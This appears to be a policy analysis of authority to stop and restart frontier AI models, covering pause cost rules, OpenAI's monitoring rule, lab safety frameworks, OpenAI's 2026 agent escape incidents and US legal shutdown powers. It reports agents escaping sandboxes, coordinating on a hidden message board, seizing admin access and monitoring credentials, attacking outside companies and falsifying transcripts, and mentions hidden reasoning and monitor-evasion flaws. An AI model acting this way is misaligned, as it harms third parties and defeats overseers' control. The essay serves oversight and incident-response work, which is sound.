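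These figures assume that the ten people judge independently. Colleagues who look at the same dashboard and talk to each other do not, so the real differences will be smaller, though in the same direction. When anyone can make the decision alone, the most worried person determines whether a model is stopped and the most confident person determines whether it is restarted.

Restarting a model safely requires more knowledge than stopping it. A responder who sees an agent contacting a server it should have no information about can stop the evaluation without understanding why this happened. Before a safe restart, somebody has to know what went wrong and whether the repair works, and few people will have read the findings. A mistaken stop is also usually easier to correct than a mistaken restart.

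Letting more people stop a model makes false alarms more likely. If each of the ten employees has a 2% chance of mistaking a harmless oddity for a danger, the chance that somebody stops the model is 18%. A lab can limit the damage by giving many people authority only over small measures. In the table, for example, anyone paged may block one tool, but only the commander may suspend a public model.

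Frequent false alarms also do harm because responders learn to dismiss alerts. NIST recommends tuning monitoring systems until both false alarms and missed incidents fall to acceptable levels. Crume and colleagues warn that an alert the recipient cannot act on is just noise. A lab should count its mistaken stops and use them to adjust the trigger, not to assess the people who ordered them.

People with the authority to stop a model have reason to be nervous about using it. An engineer who stops the company's flagship chatbot for no good reason will be remembered for it, while one who lets a doubtful run continue has usually done what most colleagues would have done. According to OpenAI's technical report, in June 2026 its on-call staff looked into early signs of the activity that led to the Hugging Face incident and advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Nothing suggests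 that they were afraid, but the case shows how natural it is to let a run continue.

Google tries to reduce the fear of blame with blameless postmortems, written reviews in which reviewers assume everyone meant well and look for faults in systems, procedures and training. A lab could go further and promise in writing not to penalise anyone for a stop ordered in good faith, though staff will find that hard to believe until someone has stopped something expensive and kept their job. Staff also need to practise stopping a model. Google's engineers act out incidents that colleagues have already solved, and a lab could similarly have junior staff suspend a test copy of its flagship model.

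Narrow restart authority has a different weakness, which is that it puts commercial pressure on the person who holds it. Everyone knows she is keeping the product off, every hour offline costs the company money, and customers' complaints reach her through the sales team. She should therefore not report to the head of the product or earn a bonus that depends on its launch. If the chief executive overrules her, he should do so in writing and inform the board. These measures leave a record of who gave in to the pressure, but they don't remove it, because she still works for a company that needs the revenue.

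The person with authority to restart a model may keep it off too long for fear of blame. Requiring her to write down a reason each time she extends the stop helps prevent this. She also needs a deputy with the same authority, or the model could stay off for a weekend because she can't be reached.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Responders with authority to stop a model still need a way to decide when to use it. A simple rule is to pause if p × H > C, where p is the probability that the alert is real, H is the harm per hour that the pause would prevent if it is real, and C is the harm per hour that the pause would cause. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if the probability of a real incident is greater than C/H.

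Suppose an agent in an internal evaluation seems to be attacking outside computers. In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a pause costs $20,000 an hour in idle servers and delayed research, and a real attack would do $2 million of damage an hour. The responders think there is a 5% chance that the alert is real, so the expected damage from letting the agent run is $100,000 an hour, five times the cost of pausing. They would be right to pause at any probability above 1%.

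About nineteen out of every twenty such pauses will be responses to false alerts. If each pause lasts three hours, the twenty cost $1.2 million in total, and the one necessary pause avoids $6 million in losses. A lab that judged its responders by the share of correct stops would record a 95% failure rate, even though the pauses saved more than they cost.

Suppose the same alert concerns a public model that hospitals use to read patient records, order tests and send prescriptions. The probability and possible damage are unchanged, but suspending the model would delay treatment and send staff back to manual work, at a cost of $500,000 an hour. Suspension is worth it only if the alert has at least a 25% chance of being real. The commander could instead let the model keep reading and summarising records but remove its ability to order tests, send prescriptions or contact other systems. This would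 cost $30,000 an hour and, we assume, prevent 90% of the harm.

| Measure | Harm avoided per hour if the alert is real (H) | Expected harm avoided at p = 5% | Cost per hour (C) | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the internal evaluation | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Suspend the hospital model | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Remove the hospital model's tools | $1,800,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 | Yes |

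Once the tools are gone, suspending the rest of the model would cost another $470,000 an hour and avoid at most $200,000 more in harm. On these numbers, the commander should not suspend the model even if she is certain the alert is real. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that removing the tools prevents 90% of the harm. If it prevented only half, suspension would become worthwhile once p passed 47%. For a model that many people depend on, learning how well the narrow measure works may therefore matter more than refining the estimate of p.

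The rule's worst omission is irreversible harm. Under the rule, damage builds up by the hour and stops when the model stops. But an agent may need only ten minutes to copy a model's weights to a foreign server, and pausing it afterwards won't get them back. Nor can a pause take back a workable pathogen design that a model has given someone. Responders should first ask whether the harm could be permanent and could spread. If so, they should pause the model before estimating p.

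Pausing the hospital model can also do permanent harm, so the commander cannot treat stopping it as the safe default. Until the hospitals have switched to a fallback, she should use the narrowest measure that blocks the irreversible part of the danger.

The rule also leaves out who bears the losses. Most of C falls on the company, while most of H may fall on strangers, so a lab that counts only its own losses will pause too rarely. The value of watching is missing from the rule as well. NIST says that observing an intruder can yield evidence but delays recovery, and that the intruder may use the time to break into more systems. Finally, p is a guess in the first hour and changes as engineers learn more, so the commander should recalculate at the start of each operational period.

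### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI announced that it had adopted a rule for severe alerts that does not require anyone to estimate a probability. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text that a model produces in one step, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These investigators examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power used for the inference it covers.

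OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour. The teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The monitoring behind the rule is mandatory when a model at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, the monitoring covers all inference with tools.

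The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If responders still disagree after half an hour, the run pauses. That suits internal work, where a pause does little harm. In the hypothetical evaluation above, responders would have had to be 99% sure that the alert was false before letting the run continue.

On the same numbers, pausing the evaluation immediately would cost $10,000 over half an hour and avoid $50,000 of expected harm. Waiting 30 minutes can still make sense if stopping has a fixed cost as well as an hourly one. If an interrupted run loses $60,000 of work, and half an hour is enough to dismiss most false alarms, checking first can be cheaper. That reasoning fails if the harm might be irreversible. According to the technical report, OpenAI's responders paged in the most severe cases have the option to end the experiments, so they do not have to wait.

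Even if every step runs on time, an hour can pass between the first concern and the pause. The main delay is now the time people take to decide what to do. In November 2026, OpenAI set out a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that stops work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

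OpenAI wants to automate some of those decisions. In August it was working on infrastructure to end evaluations if nobody answers a page, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues as the end goal. An automatic stop doesn't depend on someone being willing to oppose the product team. But it will also act on every false alarm, so it makes sense for internal evaluations long before it does for a model used in hospitals.

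A rule of this kind helps only if someone receives an alert. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including work at Anthropic, showing that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its real motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told Fortune that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their chain of thought. If a model does hide its intentions, the detectors that read internal activity offer some protection, but responders who dismiss an alert because the written reasoning looks innocent would be relying on weak evidence.

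The rule also leaves several questions of authority open. OpenAI "expects" the teams to pause, which is weaker than requiring them to, and it has not said who decides if the security team wants to stop and the research team does not. The rule applies to a training run or evaluation, according to Fortune, so it offers little guidance on when to withdraw a public model. It also does not specify who may end the pause. OpenAI promised on August 26 to write clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", and its technical report lists approval of restoration among the decision rights the company still had to clarify.

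### What the labs' safety frameworks provide

The large labs publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they require. These frameworks mainly govern decisions before a release, so they are clearer about who can block a release than about who can withdraw a released model in an emergency.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two thresholds. OpenAI will not deploy a model with High capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with Critical capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

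Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company reviews the safeguards. The group can recommend approving a deployment, testing further or strengthening the protections, but the company's leaders make the final decision, with independent oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. Those leaders also answer for the company's revenue, a pressure that a separate restart authority should reduce. OpenAI's commitment to reassess safeguards when new evidence appears could lead it to withdraw a model, but the commitment does not make anyone responsible for approving the model's return.

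These arrangements were changing in 2026. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That month, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, a restart rule should name a role and a deputy, because a team can change its name or disappear while a model is off.

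Other labs' frameworks from 2025 divided authority in different ways. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 gave deployment decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before deploying a model. If Anthropic could not adequately protect a model that had crossed a capability threshold, it would replace the model with a less capable one, and could redeploy the original once it met the required standard. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 required a corporate governance body to approve the safety case for a model with critical capabilities before general release. xAI's framework of August 2025 allowed for a temporary full shutdown until the company had a more targeted response. Labs revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions may not describe their current rules.

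Anthropic's condition for redeploying a model and xAI's condition for ending a shutdown both concern the state of the safeguards. Neither includes a deadline for deciding whether it has been met, so a model could stay off indefinitely without anyone having to give a reason.

OpenAI has since moved towards requiring evidence before training continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that a lab should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them. If it adopts the requirement, a team that wants to resume a paused run would need this documentation even if there had been no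 new alarm, but OpenAI would still have to decide who can reject the team's argument.

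## OpenAI's July 2026 incident: stop, restart and second stop

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and entered accounts at a few other companies and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had already stopped the evaluations once that month, after an outage, and restarted them two days later. The attack on Hugging Face's servers began four days after the restart.

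The evaluation, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 hacking tasks. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the trouble. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, running without its usual safeguards.

### The first stop

The agents were supposed to work alone, and many were supposed to be offline. But they all had access to a shared service that supplied software packages, and from May they used it to leave each other notes. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. The security alert of June 27 led on-call staff to the same message board, and they let an ExploitGym run continue after that alert.

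Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of the service brought it down. Responders opened an incident the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control, according to OpenAI's technical report. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Five and a half hours after opening the incident, they had a rebuilt version running with the known vulnerability blocked. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

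The responders repaired the server quickly and competently. But OpenAI later acknowledged that the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Two groups of colleagues had seen the board, but neither group's finding had reached the leaders. The rebuild also happened to wipe the agents' notes from the running service, which removed the most visible sign of a wider problem.

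Rebuilding a server did not remove the cause, because it could not change what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. Some training runs had rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The tasks had not changed either. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and agents stuck on these caused most of the trouble. Just after midnight Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on July 8, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service. Later that day they started a new message board.

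After the outage, OpenAI had good reason to restore the package service quickly, because many research projects needed it. Resuming the hacking tests that had brought it down was much less urgent, but OpenAI resumed them at full scale. On July 8 it started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents, with further batches on July 10 and 11, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Running a few dozen closely watched agents first might have shown that the problem was still there.

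The responders closed the incident when the service worked again. They should have kept it open and the evaluations off until somebody could explain why the agents had attacked the service and what would prevent them from doing so by another route. If they had searched for earlier reports about the same evaluation, they would probably have found the June alert.

### The second stop

The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13. Hugging Face's own team detected and contained it, and OpenAI had no part in ending it. Many of the agents' runs had also ended on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish. Six days later, a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own network triggered the company's second stop.

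The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an OpenAI store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The same day, agents running on a different research model found keys left behind by the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the first model would not have prevented this, because the keys would still have been there.

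Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Later that day, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21 and kept finding more activity to stop over the next eight days.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | Where the danger seemed to lie |
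|---|---|---|
| July 5 | The package service, until it was rebuilt | A compromised server |
| July 19 | ExploitGym runs already under way | One evaluation |
| July 20 | All new ExploitGym runs, and at first all outbound network access for research workloads | The evaluation and the network around it |
| By July 23 | Workloads using the research model's family, with the weights locked away | A family of models |
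| July 25 | All training and inference on the research model and models derived from it | Anything that might have inherited its behaviour |
| July 29 | One more checkpoint from the same family | A copy that the earlier search had missed |

The scope widened as OpenAI learned where else the same behaviour might appear, but it was broader at the start than the table might suggest. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI also paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. That was a sensible first measure because it gave OpenAI time to work out which models to shut down.

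OpenAI seems to have twice believed that the shutdown was complete when it was not. Staff reported that workloads for the whole model family had been shut down by July 23, yet the company stopped training and inference on the research model on July 25. Its report does not explain the discrepancy. On July 28, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, but a day later it found one remaining checkpoint. That copy had been used little, so the risk was probably small, but the delay shows how hard it is to list every copy of a model during an emergency.

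OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from customers. The commercial version runs with safeguards that were switched off for the evaluation. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The result supports the decision to keep selling the model, although OpenAI did not have it when the incident began.

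### The delay before Hugging Face knew

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. It linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20, nine days after they had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

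OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link, so the delay was almost entirely due to slow detection. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which did not cover these evaluations in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring when it already knew what behaviour to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the responders had let the run continue.

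On May 26, agents in an unrelated training run used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Still, if someone had investigated the forbidden internet access seen that month, they might have discovered this activity more than six weeks before the breach and given Hugging Face an earlier warning.

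Other critics objected to how OpenAI disclosed the incident. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* He had a point, since the announcement also encouraged security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

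At a press event on July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident because the investigation was still under way. The next day the company promised to publish its findings when the review was complete, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The technical report that followed in August provided much of the detail that had been demanded. OpenAI also conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". By then the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed the company as part of its own investigation.

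OpenAI later faced the same complaint over another incident, in which an agent had taken over a German wiki forum. OpenAI disclosed this only after several weeks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. The company replied that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and said it would change its approach. That is a fair defence for not reporting odd behaviour inside a lab, but a much weaker one when an agent has interfered with somebody else's website, because the owner needs to know.

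The known extent of the problem also grew. On July 28, OpenAI counted four accounts on four other services that its models had accessed during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more that they had accessed during other evaluations. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, after a broader review of its models' activity, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

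### Who checked the response

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the repairs, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the investigation. OpenAI regularly briefed the committee on the new restrictions and how much they slowed research. In its account, OpenAI does not identify who approved the July 7 restart.

OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers, so it was closer to a hired adviser than an independent inspector.

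The most independent check came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

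The evidence showed that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, some after recognising that it fell outside their task. However, the reviewers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale.

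The reviewers could verify very little about OpenAI's response. Their agreed period ended on July 13, six days before the second stop began. Their remit excluded OpenAI's investigation, its planned repairs and the attack on its own network. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. The dates and reasons given for each stop therefore come from OpenAI's own account.

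OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the reviewers' report, apart from the scope and terms of their work. METR reported that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR also said it worried that its investigation might discourage other companies from inviting outside reviewers, and that this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and it stands by its findings, but reviewers who depend on an invitation have a reason to be gentle.

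### The pause in training

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and attack its own research environments and to extend its monitoring. Fortune described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

OpenAI has given different reasons for the pause. On July 28, Sam Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). In August the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also pointed to the hacking abilities of Astra, which had no part in the attack. Both reasons may be true, but they would require different conditions for restarting. After an escape, OpenAI would need to show that its test environments could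 contain the models. Astra's abilities would require safeguards strong enough for a more capable model, even if nothing had escaped.

In its August 18 announcement, OpenAI did not give the dates of the pause or say what test the research environments had to pass before it could end. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, still saw the pause as a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, which need not mean a fixed delay. This is sensible, but outsiders can judge whether a lab took enough time only if it publishes the standard. Otherwise, the lab can declare the standard met whenever competition makes it unwilling to wait.

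OpenAI resumed work in stages. It fairly quickly restored a limited way for models to run code, then reviewed each research workload separately. It gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the more secure environments. Many Astra workloads were still paused on August 18. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26, while OpenAI used smaller runs to test its safeguards and look for evidence that its models behaved as intended.

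### New rules and another stop in September

In its technical report, OpenAI committed to adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. The procedure will set severity levels, each with a required response, and name the teams that must take part. Triggers for escalation will include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

These triggers would have covered the message board sightings in May and June. Under the new procedure, neither team could properly have treated what it saw as a local oddity. The published outline is less helpful for the mistake of July 7, because it does not require whoever is given the right to approve restoration to establish the cause first.

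OpenAI was also building tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent, and it planned thresholds for intervening during training. The most serious misbehaviour would lead to immediate containment, while lesser problems could be corrected during the run or before the next one.

On September 20, another agent escaped. It was doing a search task in training and was meant to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown system then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI's rule allows at most 30 minutes.

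OpenAI stopped the affected run first, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This time it published conditions for ending the pause. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI would first verify that the gap was closed and test its defences with further attacks. In July, closing the known hole had been enough to restart the evaluations.

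OpenAI had kept a few connections open for functions such as logging and authentication, and its testing agents found flaws in nearly all of them that gave a limited route to the internet, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and communication between supposedly isolated tasks among the agents' findings. Without the extra condition, OpenAI could have repaired only the gap from September 20 and restarted training with other ways out still open.

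OpenAI resumed training on October 1, at most 11 days after the escape, and announced this on October 23. It lifted only part of the stop, and frontier models must train without internet access until OpenAI considers its safeguards sufficient. It has set no date for that decision. It is unclear whether the largest run, on hold since the summer, was among the work that resumed.

Outside confirmation is still limited. On October 22, METR and Redwood reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One vulnerability could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to BNN Bloomberg, OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

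## What governments can order under existing law

OpenAI imposed all of these stops on itself. If it had refused, US officials could have ordered one only by using a power written for exports, foreign threats, wars or lawsuits, because Congress has not passed a law for stopping an AI model. The European Union has a power written for AI models, but that power has no emergency procedure.

### Export controls and is-informed letters

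The fastest power the US government has used against a model is the is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that a specified export needs a licence. Export restrictions usually come as published rules, but a letter takes effect at once and the government keeps it private. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent one to the chip maker Nvidia in August 2022 to restrict sales of certain chips to China and Russia, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

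A company that receives a letter may apply for a licence, but approval can be unlikely. One of the two legal grounds for the June letter was a regulation on military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security can use it only after finding an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in a listed country, such as China or Russia. Officials then review licence applications "with a presumption of denial". The regulation sets no end date, so the requirement stays until the department withdraws it or a court intervenes.

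Few people outside the department can delay a letter. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted export control decisions from the act's rulemaking and judicial review provisions (Justia, *Administrative procedure*, 2024). A company can still argue that an order exceeds the law or violates the Constitution. One of Anthropic's customers sued in June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

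The letter's other legal ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies. The section allows interim controls, including by letter, on technologies that several agencies have together identified as essential to national security. The identification process must include a period for public comment, according to the text on FindLaw. The section is therefore a poor basis for an emergency order unless officials have already identified the technology.

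It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the user receives only an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this does not release the underlying technology, because the user never sees the weights or code. Mayer Brown adds that BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked this power.

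The government can reply that people abroad could acquire some of the technology by training a rival model on a large number of answers, a technique called distillation. But export rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the US exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein sets out a better argument, that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as information needed to build tools for a cyberattack. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if the developer's filters could not reliably catch them.

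Congress also exempted "informational materials", such as books and films, from some economic controls. The Harvard Law Review essay describes this exemption as a limit on sanctions but not on export regulations. However, a clause in the section on emerging technologies forbids Commerce from using that section to control anything the exemption covers. If a court decided that a model or its answers were informational materials, the June letter would lose one of its two grounds.

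Even a lawful letter restricts only foreign access. Anthropic withdrew its models from everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, as Maldonado (2026) explains in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*. A company that could check nationality could keep serving Americans. A letter would also have been of little use against OpenAI's agents in July, because the danger came from a research model running inside the company.

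The government can also pressure companies with the threat of a letter. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show officials a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. The administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Such requests are fast and flexible, but they require no published finding and leave a company with no order to appeal. The rules of the voluntary arrangement were still secret in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

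### Emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, though an existing declaration might be enough, such as the one President Obama made in 2015 about foreign cyberattacks. Presidents mostly use the act for sanctions. An order can take effect as soon as the president signs it, and it lasts until the president lifts it or the emergency behind it ends, unless a court strikes it down first.

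The act would work better against a dangerous Chinese model on sale in the United States than against an American one. If an American company's model malfunctions in American offices, the threat does not come from abroad, and most of the transactions involve no foreigner. The exemption for informational materials applies here too. Judges may also resist reading the act broadly, since the Supreme Court recently struck down most of the emergency tariffs President Trump had imposed under it.

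The Korean War-era Defense Production Act gives the president power over private industry for national defence. He can require companies to put government orders first and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities". The Institute for Law & AI suggests that he could in theory order a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model, or reserve chips for companies that meet safety conditions. The institute thinks such orders are unlikely and says they would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act.

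The US government has rarely used the Defense Production Act's allocation power. The institute found that it had not been used since the Cold War, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, counts the redirection of medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic as a use. Both consider the power's limits uncertain. An allocation order could probably take computing capacity away from a developer within days, but it would be an indirect way to stop a model.

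The act is better suited to keeping a model running than to stopping one. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Refusing an order under the act can be a crime, so a developer with a priority order from the Pentagon might hesitate before suspending the model it covers. A law on emergency stops should specify whether the duty to stop or the priority order takes precedence.

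These powers may no longer be in force. According to Rozenshtein, Congress had extended the act through September 2026. On October 8, the Energy Department (2026) announced plans to spend up to $150 million under the part of the act that funds industry. That suggests Congress extended the act again, but it is only indirect evidence that the power to compel companies is still in force.

### Networks and federal computers

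Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the nearest thing in US law to an internet kill switch. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes its powers as available in wartime or a national emergency, but for wire networks, the official text on GovInfo requires the president to first proclaim that a state or threat of war exists. He can then close any "facility or station for wire communication", which might include the cables connecting a data centre. He could not use this power against a rogue agent unless he treated it as a threat of war.

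A national emergency is enough for the president to close radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could arguably cover most of the computers in a data centre, though it doubts that courts would agree. A president seems to have used the power before, because notes in the official text of the law list an order on the control of radio stations from December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The institute, however, states that no president has used it. Nobody has tested the power against a modern network.

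The power over wire networks expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends, which is a clearer limit than most emergency powers have. The law also lets Congress set an earlier date by a resolution that the president does not sign, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling against similar arrangements probably makes such a resolution unenforceable. A company that defies an order under this power risks a fine of only $5,000, or $20,000 if it intended to harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

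The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue emergency directives when it knows of, or reasonably suspects, a substantial threat to federal computer systems. In December 2020, after hackers had compromised the network software SolarWinds Orion, CISA told civilian agencies to disconnect it immediately and report back by noon the next day. CISA could also order agencies to disconnect an AI model. A directive stays in force until CISA closes it. It covers only the systems of civilian federal agencies, including systems that contractors run for them, so the model's developer could continue serving everyone else.

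The government can also stop buying a model. In February 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. A judge in California blocked one designation in March and struck it down in August. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The outcomes differed because the designations rested on different statutes. Neither designation stopped Anthropic from running its models for the public. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and threatens protected speech.

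### Asking a court

A federal judge can order a company to stop running a model, including one it has never released. The quickest such order is a temporary restraining order, which the judge can issue on the day it is requested. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge can issue it without hearing from the company if sworn evidence shows that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the company could be heard. The order binds the company, its staff and anyone knowingly working with them.

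An order made without notice expires after at most 14 days. The judge can extend it for a similar period if there is good reason, or for longer if the company agrees. The company can ask the judge to lift the order on two days' notice, and the judge must hold a hearing as soon as possible on whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which can last until trial. This is a good model for an emergency power because the government can act on limited evidence but must present more within two weeks, and an independent judge decides whether the order continues.

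A judge needs a legal claim to rule on, and danger alone is not enough. The federal law against hacking generally requires intent, which a developer may not have had if its agents broke into other companies by accident. The victims could sue for negligence or interference with their property, but they would first have to know whose agents were responsible.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. The Institute for Law & AI thinks releasing a model without proper safety work might qualify as unfair. In past settlements, the FTC has made companies delete models trained on illegally collected data, which is the most permanent way to stop a model. But it developed these powers to protect consumers, and they are not well suited to stopping an AI agent that attacks a power company.

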